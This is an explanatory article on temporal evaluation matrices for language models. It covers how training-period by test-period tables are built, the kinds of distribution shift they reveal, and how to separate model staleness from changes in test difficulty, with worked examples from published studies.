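# Testing language models across time: train-period by test-period matrices and what they show about reliability

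## What is a temporal matrix, and what question does it answer?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to classify or produce new text. The text it learns from is usually older than the text it is used on, sometimes by years. A temporal matrix is a table that measures how much this age gap hurts the model's performance. To make one, researchers divide a dated collection of text into periods, train a model on each period and test every model on every period. Each row holds the scores for one training period and each column the scores for one test period, so one cell shows how well a model trained on text from 2015 does on text from 2020, and another shows the reverse.

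Such tables answer a weakness in the ordinary way of testing models, which is the random split.

### The random split and its assumption

A developer with 100,000 labelled tweets will normally shuffle them regardless of date, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. The test score then serves as an estimate of how the model will do on future tweets.

For that estimate to be fair, the training data, the test data and the future data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Swapping a tweet in the training set with one from next year would leave the whole collection exactly as probable as before. The usual way to ensure this is to assume that every example is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) point out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* that most methods of supervised learning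 (learning from examples with known answers) make this assumption. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that, under this assumption, the error on held-back data is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, neither too high nor too low on average. Without it, the held-back score still measures performance on text from the same period, but doesn't guarantee similar performance next year.

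A case from handwriting recognition, retold by Thomas and colleagues, shows that this failure can happen even when time isn't the cause. In an early competition at NIST, the US standards institute, the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-back Census handwriting did substantially worse on the students' handwriting. Yann LeCun later rebuilt the data as MNIST, the well-known set of handwritten digits, with both groups of writers in both the training and test sets. The same fix can't prepare a model for future text, because next year's text isn't available to include in this year's training set.

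Real-world text breaks the assumption because people always find new topics to discuss, as Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*. The web as a whole also changes. Thomas and colleagues examined three large collections of web pages that developers use to train large language models (LLMs), with pages from 2013 to as late as 2025. Documents grew longer over the years, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from its 2013 starting point almost every year. Some of this change came from how the pages were collected. The sharpest jump came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. "Change over time" in a dataset can therefore mean that people write differently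 or that the text was collected differently, and both hurt a model's performance.

### Three ways for the data to change

Statisticians describe a classification dataset by the joint probability P(x, y) of an input x, such as a tweet, and its label y, such as the party of the tweet's author. This probability factors as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), and each standard term for a kind of change refers to a change in one of these factors.

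In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tests a detector of machine-written text that was trained on data from 2010. Its predictions on human writing grew gradually worse up to 2020, which the paper attributes to a change in how people write. The detector's predictions on AI-generated text stayed fairly stable, which fits that explanation. The correct label did not change, since a paragraph written by a person is human writing in either year.

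Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(y), while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, collected tweets by US politicians and found more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015. By 2020 the ratio had reversed. For a tweet whose wording is equally common in both parties, the better guess was Republican in 2015, at odds of about two to one, and Democrat in 2020, at about the same odds. A model that has learned the 2015 ratio will misclassify most such tweets in 2020, even if neither party has changed its vocabulary.

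Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(y | x), so that the same words call for a different label. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmark datasets for studying change over time, gives the example of "neural network attack". In arXiv preprints, the phrase was at first a popular keyword in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. A classifier that assigns papers to fields by title alone would have to revise what it had learned. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (Michel, 2021) gives the less clear-cut example of words such as "queer", which some speakers use as an insult and others have reclaimed. A toxicity filter may be unable to determine the label without knowing who is speaking.

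The names for these shifts are not settled. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), which is called concept shift above. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) follow Michel and keep "label shift" for a change in the mix. They also caution that the three kinds rarely occur alone. In the politicians' tweets, for example, the party mix reversed while the vocabulary was also changing. A temporal matrix records the combined effect of all these changes on a score but does not show which of them occurred.

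### Models and scores

A model can be trained on old text during pretraining, fine-tuning, or both. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict words across a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as tweets labeled with the author's political party.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 is calculated for each class. For the class "Republican", it is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "Republican" labels that are correct and the share of Republican tweets that it finds. Studies often report macro F1, which averages the F1 of all classes and so gives rare and common classes equal weight. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing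 among 20 equally likely words.

### The notation M(i,j)

In a temporal matrix with periods numbered 1 to K, rows are training periods and columns are test periods. The cell M(i,j) is the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. Holzinger and Colletti use the same layout, but they train the model for row i on all data up to and including period i (cumulative training), whereas other studies train it on period i alone (single-period training).

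In the diagonal cells, M(j,j), the training and test data come from the same period but contain different examples. The result is the aligned score for that period, which is what a random split within the period would give. In forward cells, the test period is later than the training period, as in real use, and in backward cells it is earlier. A cell's temporal gap is j minus i, which is positive for forward cells and negative for backward ones. A matrix over six years has 36 cells, with six on the diagonal, 15 forward and 15 backward. A chronological split, in which all the training data precede all the test data, corresponds to a single forward cell.

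Each row of the matrix shows one model's scores on text from different periods. The change in score as the test period moves later is the model's deterioration, which its owner would notice if they didn't retrain it. Each column shows how different models score on the same text. The change in score down the column, as the training data becomes more recent, is the adaptation gain, or how much retraining would have improved the score. A related quantity, the staleness loss, is the aligned score on test period j minus the score on that period of a model trained on another period i, or M(j,j) − M(i,j).

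Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, argue for treating these as two independent questions: does a model get worse over time, and could a retrained one do better now? Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had only one column. The researchers trained models on several periods and tested them all on the last. Such a design can show that newer training data help, but it follows no model from one test period to the next and so cannot show that any model deteriorated. It also leans heavily on one test period, which may be odd. Twitter, for example, raised its character limit in late 2017, and the tweets of 2018 were longer and mentioned more people, places and organisations than those of earlier years. (Readers who go to the paper itself should know that Agarwal and Nenkova print the matrix the other way round, with training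 years as columns.)

The matrix also tests exchangeability, the assumption that dates carry no information. If that assumption held and every row had the same amount of training data, scores would differ only by chance from cell to cell. Scores on the diagonal that differ clearly from those around them are evidence that dates do carry information.

### An example with two years

The politicians' tweets give a matrix small enough to read in full. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to identify a politician's party from the text of a single tweet. They left out independents and anyone who had changed party, and kept the training sets for different years about equal in size. Both rows start from the same pretrained model, and only the labelled tweets differ. The scores are macro F1 out of 100. They are useful for learning to read the table, but they are weak evidence of how fast a current system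 would decay, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and later models have long since overtaken it.

| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on 2015** | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| **Trained on 2020** | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The top left cell is the aligned score for 2015. With training labels from the same year as the test tweets, the model told the parties apart very well. The top right cell is the forward score. On tweets from five years later, the same model scored 48.4, which is about what guessing gives. A coin flip would score 50 if the two classes were equally common. With classes at two to one, roughly the ratio in these data, it would get an F1 of about 57 on the larger class and 40 on the smaller, for an average of 48.6. Someone relying on the model in 2020 would therefore have done as well by flipping a coin, though the model was not necessarily answering at random. It could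 have got the same F1 by being right about some subjects and consistently wrong about others.

A model trained on labels from 2020 scored 78.0 on that year's test data (bottom right cell), so the task was still feasible in 2020. The remaining cell is the backward one, where the same model is tested on the earlier period. Its score of 45.8 is just as poor as the forward cell's, so the newer training data improved results only for 2020.

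The fall along the top row is 43 points. The gain from newer labels, shown in the right-hand column, is 29.6 points. It is smaller than the fall because 2020 was also a harder year for the model trained on it. The row is useful for deciding whether to keep trusting the old model, and the column for deciding whether to pay for new labels. With only the two years at the ends of the range, the matrix cannot show whether the decline was steady or sudden; that requires the years in between.

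A random split over all the years would have put tweets from every year in both the training and test sets, so the model would have had labelled examples from each year it was tested on. The split would have produced a single number, and nobody could have worked out the 48.4 from it.

### Where the design came from

For text classifiers, the design goes back to *Examining Temporality in Document Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2018). Huang and Paul divided six collections into time intervals, including Yelp reviews, newspaper articles from 1950 onwards and US party platforms from 1948 onwards. For every pair of intervals, they trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other. The classifiers were simple logistic regressions on counts of words and short phrases. To keep the comparison fair, they reduced every interval's training data to the size of the smallest.

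They also tried seasons in place of years, so that a classifier trained on January to March, whatever the year, met text from July to September. On news about the economy a mismatch of season cost about 10 points of F1. On Yelp hotel reviews it cost virtually nothing, and the matrix came out almost flat, as it should when the periods are interchangeable. (Seasons repeat, so forward and backward have no meaning in that version.)

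A similar table arose separately in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined a matrix R in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has finished learning task i. The rows are successive states of a single model, and the columns are different tasks, such as recognising digits at different angles of rotation. In a temporal matrix, by contrast, the columns share nominally the same task and differ because the world has changed. The main concern in continual learning is forgetting, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure with backward transfer, the average of R(T,i) − R(i,i) over the tasks before the last one, T. A large negative value means that learning later tasks has reduced accuracy on earlier ones.

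Yao and colleagues combined the two lines of work by adapting the continual-learning matrix to data with real timestamps. They scored each model on the next several periods, which keeps only the forward cells nearest the diagonal. Holzinger and Colletti built on that work and filled in the backward cells as well. Thomas and colleagues have since applied the design to pretraining. They pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of their web collections and tabulated L(s,t), the prediction error of the year-s model on text from year t.

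## How is a temporal matrix built?

Researchers build temporal matrices in much the same way whether the text is tweets, news or book reviews. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the date that places each example on the timeline.
2. Cut the timeline into periods.
3. Reduce every period to the same number of examples.
4. Set aside part of each period's data for testing, and usually a smaller part for tuning.
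5. Train a model on each period, and repeat the training with several random seeds. (A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the model meets the examples.)
6. Test every model on every period's test data, and enter the average over the seeds in the cell M(i,j).

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, write out the last two steps as nested loops, one over training years and one over test years. They ran the loops on two collections of tweets and one of Amazon book reviews, using 75% of each year's data for training, 10% for tuning and 15% for testing. Deciding on dates, sizes and which examples to keep apart is harder than programming the loops, and a poor choice can produce a pattern that looks like ageing.

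### Which date counts

A text can have separate dates for writing, publication and annotation. The first two are the same for a tweet but can be years apart for a Wikipedia article, because editors keep rewriting the same sentences. As Agarwal and Nenkova point out, dating an article by its first appearance puts later text in an earlier period. Recorded dates can also be wrong. Luu and colleagues kept a news article only if its text mentioned the recorded year and no later year. This crude filter also removes correctly dated articles about next year's plans.

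The labelling date matters when standards change. Luu and colleagues warn that labels for controversy or social norms may be anachronistic if annotators add them long after the text was written. A matrix built on such labels would miss some of the concept shift, because the labels for every period would reflect the standards of the year they were added.

Some datasets give only approximate dates. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) used an intensive-care database that records each patient's date only as a three-year range. They took the middle of the range as the date, so 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018 had many more patients than the years between.

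When labels take time to arrive, the date used to sort the data can bias the test set. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, trained models to predict from a trial's plan whether it would have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. They used 42,112 completed trials, since an unfinished trial has no label yet. They first planned to sort the trials by start date and test on the most recent 15%. But among recently started trials, only the short ones had finished, and short trials tend to enrol fewer people. The test set would have over-represented short, small trials, and a model's score could have changed for that reason alone. They sorted by completion date instead, which reduced the difference in enrolment between the training and test sets.

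The same bias would affect the last rows and columns of a temporal matrix. But sorting by completion date means the periods no longer show when people wrote the text, because a trial that ended in 2024 may have a plan written in 2016. Another option is to keep the writing date and leave out recent periods until the slow cases have been resolved. Late labels also mean that some models in the matrix could not have existed by their test period. Zhou and colleagues predict whether cancer patients survive for five years. A model trained on patients diagnosed in 2005 could not have existed before 2010, so its score on patients from 2006 describes a situation that no hospital could have faced.

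### Cutting the timeline and equalising the periods

Short periods show change in more detail but contain fewer examples. Alongside their two text datasets, Holzinger and Colletti included a collection of American school yearbook portraits, which models had to classify as male or female. They divided it into 104 one-year periods. For 1905, the aligned scores of all 21 models are multiples of ten, from 40% to 70%. Two test portraits, each classified by models from five seeds, would produce scores in multiples of ten. Whatever the true number of portraits, a cell like this gives almost no information about how good a model is.

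Longer periods solve that problem but can make the temporal gap hard to interpret. For a task on computer-science abstracts, Luu and colleagues needed periods with similar amounts of data, so they used 1980–1999, 2000–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2016. Two abstracts from adjacent periods could therefore be anywhere from one to 24 years apart.

Each period also needs examples of every class. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, studied four collections of social media posts used to test rumour detectors. In two of them, the rumours and non-rumours came from different times, so a simple cut by date would have left some periods with only one class. Mu and colleagues therefore sorted each class by date separately and trained on the oldest 70% of each. That works for a single split but not for a matrix, because the rumours and non-rumours in one "period" would have different dates.

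The periods need equal amounts of data because a model usually does better with more training data. Agarwal and Nenkova cut every period down to the size of the smallest. Alkhalifa and colleagues also kept the proportions of the labels the same in every year, which removes label shift from what the matrix measures. If Luu and colleagues had done this with the politicians' tweets, the reversal in the party mix could not have contributed to the 43-point fall between 2015 and 2020. Fixed proportions suit a study of changing language, but estimating how a model will do in use requires proportions that vary as they do in reality.

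### How leakage inflates the diagonal

The training and test data in a diagonal cell are in effect a small random split of one period, so they can share near-duplicates or authors. The model can then do well by recognising what it has already seen. This makes the diagonal score too high, and the drop to the neighbouring cells looks like an effect of time.

People often repeat a rumour in almost the same words within a few days, and a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Mu and colleagues looked for test posts that differed from a training post by no more than about 20 characters, or two or three words. With random splits, 14% to 30% of test posts had such a near-copy in the training set, compared with 2% to 7% with chronological splits. In the Twitter 15 collection, the pretrained language model BERT correctly classified all 35 such test posts in the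 random split.

*Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) concludes that rumour detectors are accurate only on posts very similar to those in their training data. The counts from Mu and colleagues don't support such a strong claim, at least if "similar" means similar wording. Without the 35 near-copies, BERT still classified 102 of the remaining 114 posts correctly (89%), compared with 57% on the chronological split. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Posts about the same event in different words may explain more, since most rumours on one topic appeared very close together in time.

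This kind of overlap should fade quickly in both directions. If scores are high on the diagonal, drop sharply one period away and change little after that, leakage may be the cause. Leakage is a less likely explanation for a decline that continues steadily over several periods.

The usual remedy is to split the data by group, so that everything from one author, patient or conversation goes into either the training set or the test set. Zhou and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, because one patient can have several. Agarwal and Nenkova took only two sentences from any newspaper article in one of their datasets. Luu and colleagues do not report separating the politicians' tweets by author, so their model may have learned to recognise individual politicians. That would help it in later years only while the same people were still tweeting, so part of the apparent ageing could come from turnover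 among politicians. Ruling this out would require keeping each author in the same set across the whole timeline, which takes many authors.

Pretraining can also cause leakage. Mu and colleagues note that BERT was pretrained after all four rumour collections had been released, so its pretraining data may include text about the events in the test set. Agarwal and Nenkova found little sign that such overlap changed their results, but they recommend reporting the dates of both the pretraining data and the labelled data.

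### One period, all the past or a moving window

Researchers also have to decide how much of the past each model trains on. Single-period training is the best choice for isolating the effect of time, because every row has the same amount of data and the rows differ only in the date of that data and in chance. But it is artificial, since few developers would throw away their older labels. Luu and colleagues expect that models trained on several periods together would score higher.

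Cumulative training is closer to practice, but it gives later models more data. With ten periods of equal size, the last model learns from ten times as many examples as the first. If scores improve down a column, the reason could be newer data or more data, which is why Agarwal and Nenkova avoided this design. Cumulative training also changes what the backward cells measure. The 2020 model has already trained on 2015 data, so its score on 2015 measures how well it has retained the past, whereas under single-period training the same cell measures how well a model trained only on 2020 data performs on 2015.

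A sliding window is a compromise in which each model learns from a fixed number of recent periods. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a three-year window to predict loan outcomes, so the model tested on loans from 2015 learns from those issued in 2012 to 2014. Successive models share two of their three years of data, so neighbouring rows should differ less than they would with single-period training.

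Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of recent data from the effect of more data by training three models at each date. The first was trained on the last four periods, the second on all the data so far, and the third on a random sample of that data, the same size as the four-period window. Because the first and third models have equal amounts of data, comparing them shows the value of recent data, while comparing the second and third shows the value of having more.

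*Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of each effect in predicting deaths from COVID-19. On the smallest dataset, about 35,000 patients, the full history beat both the window and the sample, which did equally well, so quantity mattered more than recency. On the largest, about 940,000 patients, the window beat both the sample and the full history, which did equally well, so recency mattered more. Both datasets were tables of patient records, but the same comparison would work for text.

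Three of the main studies made these choices differently:

| | Luu and colleagues | Agarwal and Nenkova | Holzinger and Colletti |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data for row i** | Period i only | Period i only | All periods up to i |
| **Amount of training data** | Roughly equal in every row | Equal in every row | Grows with each row |
| **Cells** | Forward, diagonal and backward | Forward only | Forward, diagonal and backward |
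| **Test data** | A separate test set for each period | The whole of each later period | 30% of the period in diagonal and backward cells, all of it in forward cells |
| **Seeds** | 5 | 3 | 5 for images, 3 for text |

Agarwal and Nenkova left out the diagonal because their smallest dataset had only 2,000 labelled sentences a year, too few to divide into training, tuning and test sets. This rules out inflated diagonal scores, but it also leaves no aligned scores from which to calculate staleness loss as defined above.

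Holzinger and Colletti tested models on all the data from future periods to make the forward scores more precise. As a result, the cells in one column do not all use the same test examples. The model trained up to 2019 is tested on everything from 2020, while the model trained up to 2020 is tested on 30% of it. Because they chose the 30% at random, the two sets should be about equally hard on average, but they can differ by chance when a period has little data. Using the same 30% in every cell would make the scores in a column strictly comparable, but the forward scores would be noisier.

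### Where the tuning data may come from

Tuning means choosing settings, such as when to stop training, by checking the model on examples it has not learned from. Agarwal and Nenkova set aside 20% of the training period's data for this. Several earlier studies used examples from the test year, which a developer could not do because that year's labelled text would not exist yet. Agarwal and Nenkova found that tuning on the test year can exaggerate the gain from recent training data, though they do not report those experiments in detail.

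Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used a benchmark of dated tables on subjects such as delivery times and home insurance. The benchmark's standard procedure was to train on the older part of the past data, tune on the newer part and test on what came after. Cai and Ye kept the same test data but chose the tuning examples at random from all the past data. Performance improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods.

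The main reason is that the standard procedure reserves the newest data for tuning, so the model learns from older examples. Cai and Ye checked this on three of the methods. When they moved the training data closer to the test period and changed nothing else, performance rose by 1.62%. They also compared tuning sets while keeping the training and test data fixed, and performance was 0.59% better when the time gap between training and tuning data was closer to the gap between training and test data.

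The two findings are compatible because they concern different data. Agarwal and Nenkova warn against tuning on data from the test period. Cai and Ye didn't do this, since their random split mixed only data from before the cutoff. A researcher can follow both by keeping the test period out of tuning and splitting the earlier data in whatever way gives the best model.

In Cai and Ye's experiments, however, a random division raised the standard deviation of the scores by an average of 154% compared with the standard procedure. They proposed training on the newest past data and tuning on the oldest, which improved performance about as much as the random division did (by 2.18%) but raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

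In a single-period matrix this choice makes little difference, because all the training and tuning data come from the same period. It matters more with cumulative training. If a researcher keeps the whole of 2020 for tuning, the model in the row for 2020 was trained only on data through 2019, and every temporal gap in that row is one year longer than its label. Holzinger and Colletti avoided the problem by training every model for a fixed number of passes through the data and keeping the final version. With this method, some models may stop training too early or too late.

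### Seeds and cost

Two training runs on the same data can give noticeably different models, especially when the dataset is small. On one chronological split of the Twitter 15 rumours, BERT averaged an F1 of 52.8 ± 5.6 over five runs. With only one run per cell, a reader could not tell whether a two-point gain came from adaptation or from chance. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise, but not the error from an unusual test period or a small test set. Agarwal and Nenkova wanted a significance test that covered variation between both seeds and periods, but left its design to future work.

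For ten periods and five seeds, the full procedure takes 10 × 5 = 50 training runs. Testing each of the 50 models on all ten periods takes 500 evaluations, five for each of the 100 cells. A study of forward cells alone needs no model for the last period, so it takes 45 training runs and 225 evaluations.

Cumulative training also takes 50 runs, but they are longer. For each seed, the models train on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 periods' worth of data, compared with ten for single-period training. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, cumulative training takes five and a half times as long. For K periods, the ratio is (K + 1)/2.

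Comparing several kinds of model multiplies the computing time again. Holzinger and Colletti had 222 combinations of dataset, model and seed, each with its own matrix. Training took about 413 hours on Nvidia A100 processors and evaluation another 248. On the Amazon reviews, evaluation took longer than training (137 hours against 117). These totals are low because the text models were small networks added to a fixed language model. Retraining a large language model for every row would take far more computing time. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest using smaller models when computing power is limited, since the trends went in the same direction at every size they tried.

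Labels can be a greater obstacle than computing, because every period needs its own. Only the smallest of Agarwal and Nenkova's four datasets, with 2,000 sentences a year, needed annotation by hand. The labels for the other three already existed as star ratings, newspaper sections and the capital letters in published sentences. Luu and colleagues also used existing labels for several tasks, including star ratings and the names of publishers. Published matrices therefore tend to cover tasks with existing labels, which are not always the tasks that people most need a model to do.

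## When a score falls, is the model stale or is the test period harder?

The model trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 lost 43 points of F1 when tested on tweets from 2020, partly because 2020 was a harder year. If both periods have an aligned score, simple arithmetic separates the loss due to the test period from the loss due to the model's age.

### Splitting the fall in two

The change in a model's score between its own period i and a later period j is M(i,j) − M(i,i). Adding and subtracting the aligned score M(j,j) leaves this unchanged and gives:

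M(i,j) − M(i,i) = [M(j,j) − M(i,i)] + [M(i,j) − M(j,j)]

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on text from its own training period, so neither is out of date. It measures the change in test-period difficulty and is negative when period j is harder. The second bracket compares an old and an up-to-date model on the same text, so it equals minus the staleness loss. For the politicians' tweets, the change in score is −43.0 = −13.4 − 29.6, so a little under a third of the fall would have occurred even with a model trained on fresh labels.

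"Difficulty" here covers anything that lowers the score of an up-to-date model. The tweets may have become vaguer, the labelling less careful, or the mix of classes less favourable to the F1 score.

A single row can't show which period is harder. The model trained on 2015 data scored 43.0 points lower on 2020 than on 2015, while the model trained on 2020 data scored 32.2 points lower on 2015 than on 2020, so each model's row, read alone, makes the other model's year look much harder.

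Luu and colleagues published the same four scores, for the first and last periods, on all eight of their tasks. The table below applies the identity to each task. The scores are macro F1, except for summarisation, where they measure overlap with a human-written summary.

| Task | Change in the old model's score | Change in the aligned score | Old model minus aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet | −43.0 | −13.4 | −29.6 |
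| Publisher of a news article | −41.7 | −5.9 | −35.8 |
| Type of a scientific term | −10.7 | +4.6 | −15.3 |
| News summarisation | −7.4 | −4.6 | −2.8 |
| Conference of an AI paper | −7.0 | +6.0 | −13.0 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | −5.4 | +0.3 | −5.7 |
| Framing of a news article | −1.0 | +6.4 | −7.4 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The framing task is to pick out the main angle of an article from 15 options. The later articles were easier for an up-to-date model, and the old model scored 7.4 points below it on them. The old model's own score had fallen by only one point, so it would have looked stable to anyone tracking it alone. For summarisation, the later articles were harder. The old model lost 7.4 points, but an up-to-date model would also have lost 4.6.

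Benchmarks such as Wild-Time usually report a model's accuracy on its own period next to its average accuracy on later ones. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that the gap between the two reflects both the model's failure to adapt and a real increase in difficulty. In their example from the school yearbook portraits, one model's accuracy around 1970 was about 99% on its own period and 77% on the years that followed. That 77% was about 90% of what the same method achieved with up-to-date training, which puts the up-to-date accuracy at roughly 86%. About 13 of the 22 points lost were therefore due to difficulty and nine to staleness. Iovine and colleagues attribute the drop largely to difficulty, which fits these figures, but the nine points lost to staleness are not negligible.

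### What rows and columns can show

Agarwal and Nenkova's distinction between deterioration and adaptation gain matches the identity. Deterioration is measured along a row, where one model is tested on several periods, so it includes both staleness and changes in difficulty. Adaptation gain is measured down a column, where the test is the same for every model, so difficulty doesn't change. But a column has only one score for each model, which is why Agarwal and Nenkova hold that one fixed test year can't show deterioration.

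Luu and colleagues instead fixed the test period and varied the training period to keep the test set's difficulty constant. They treat the loss from staleness as a kind of "regret".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Luu and colleagues repeated the comparison for several test periods, so one unusual year can't decide their results as it could in the single-column studies that Agarwal and Nenkova criticise. The designs also measure different things, since a row shows whether an old model's answers are still good enough and a column shows whether new labels would improve them.

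A team that monitors its model's score and retrains whenever it falls might have expected to recover 7.4 points on news summarisation, but would have gained 2.8. It would probably never have retrained the framing model, where new labels raised the score by 7.4 points.

### A model that seems to improve with age

Agarwal and Nenkova's results on finding names in tweets show how widely the conclusions drawn from a row and a column can differ. The data come from *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition* (Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro, 2020) and consist of 2,000 English tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019, in which annotators marked every person, organisation and location. The score is F1 over whole names, so a model gets credit only when it finds the exact words of a name and labels it with the right type.

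One set of models used GloVe, a 2014 collection of fixed numerical representations of words. The other used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. Each score is an average over three seeds.

**GloVe**

| Trained on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2014** | 55.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 51.1 | 54.1 |
| **2015** | | 57.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| **2016** | | | 59.4 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
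| **2017** | | | | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| **2018** | | | | | 63.0 |

**RoBERTa**

| Trained on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2014** | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| **2015** | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| **2016** | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| **2017** | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| **2018** | | | | | 80.0 |

The RoBERTa model trained on 2014 data scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. Comparing scores only within this row would miss the benefit of newer training data. In the 2019 column, the model trained on 2018 data scored 80.0, which is 2.2 points higher than the 2014 model.

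Nearly all of the improvement came in the last step, from 2018 to 2019. The four RoBERTa models tested on both years gained between 9.6 and 10.0 points, whether their training tweets came from 2014 or 2017. Such a uniform gain suggests that the 2019 test tweets were easier.

One possible reason for a change in test difficulty is that Twitter doubled its character limit from 140 to 280 in November 2017. Agarwal and Nenkova infer from the longer tweets of 2018 that measuring adaptation on that year alone might greatly overstate the benefit of retraining. Their own matrix doesn't support this for RoBERTa. Moving from the oldest to the newest training data raised its score by 0.8 points on 2018, less than on 2016 (2.6), 2017 (2.0) or 2019 (2.2).

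The new limit is also a poor explanation for the 2019 jump. It already applied throughout 2018, and all three RoBERTa models tested on both 2017 and 2018 did slightly worse on 2018. The share of tweets close to the new limit took about six months to level off, so some of the effect could have come late, but a delayed effect of ten points is unlikely.

The labels are a more likely cause. Two annotators marked each tweet, and they agreed on every name in only 78% of tweets. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro planned to use 2019 as their only test year, so one or the other of them checked the labels on every 2019 tweet and corrected them where necessary. Cleaner labels raise a good model's score, because a wrong label makes a right answer count as an error. The number of marked names also rose from 1,262 in 2017 to 1,460 in 2018 and 2,081 in 2019. Some of the 2019 increase could be names that the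 annotators had overlooked, though people may also have mentioned more names that year.

Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro report that the corrections did not affect their conclusions. This is plausible because their design had a single column, so every model was scored against the same improved test labels. The corrections become a problem only when comparing 2019 with 2018 along a row, as readers of the full matrix are likely to do.

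A result from Luu and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the same tweets but told the model where each name was, so it only had to choose the type. The aligned scores were almost the same in 2014 (74.3) and 2019 (74.6). If 2019 was easier mainly because its annotations were more complete, scores should be higher for finding names but not for choosing their types. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and neither tested the effect of the corrections.

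Agarwal and Nenkova measured no aligned scores, so the identity doesn't apply exactly to their matrix. The nearest substitute is the score of the model trained one year before each test. With that substitute, the RoBERTa model trained on 2014 gains 10.3 points from 2015 to 2019, which splits into +12.5 from an easier test year and −2.2 from staleness. The GloVe model's change of −1.1 splits into +7.8 and −8.9, so its row looks almost flat because the easier test year offset most of the staleness. These figures slightly understate staleness if a one-year-old model is already a little out of date.

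### How one test year decides the deterioration score

Agarwal and Nenkova summarise a matrix with a deterioration score and an adaptation score. The deterioration score is the average change in a fixed model's score from one test year to the next, M(i,j+1) − M(i,j). A negative value means that models did worse on later test years. The adaptation score is the average change on a fixed test year when the training data is one year newer, M(i+1,j) − M(i,j). A positive value means that retraining helped. With five training years and five test years, each average covers ten differences.

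These differences telescope. In the row for 2014, the four yearly changes add up to the 2019 score minus the 2015 score, and everything in between cancels out. For RoBERTa, the changes in the four rows with more than one score add up to:

(77.8 − 67.5) + (78.3 − 72.0) + (78.9 − 70.3) + (78.3 − 68.6) = 34.9

Dividing by ten gives the published deterioration score of +3.5. Every row ends in 2019, so the unusual test year enters the calculation four times, and the scores in the middle of each row have no effect.

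Each score also has an anchored version. Anchored deterioration compares every later score in a row with the first score in that row. Anchored adaptation compares every score in a column with the score of the model trained on 2014 data. The scores in the middle no longer cancel, but four of the ten differences still come from the 2019 tests. The table gives the published scores next to scores recalculated from the published matrix without the 2019 tests, which leaves six differences.

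| | GloVe, all years | GloVe, without 2019 | RoBERTa, all years | RoBERTa, without 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterioration, year to year** | −0.1 | −1.6 | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| **Deterioration, anchored** | −1.3 | −2.0 | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| **Adaptation, year to year** | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| **Adaptation, anchored** | +4.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +1.6 |

Without 2019, RoBERTa's apparent improvement becomes a slight decline. The adaptation scores barely change, except the anchored one for GloVe, and all stay positive. The identity predicts this, because an easy test year raises every score in its column by a similar amount, and that increase cancels out in comparisons between models.

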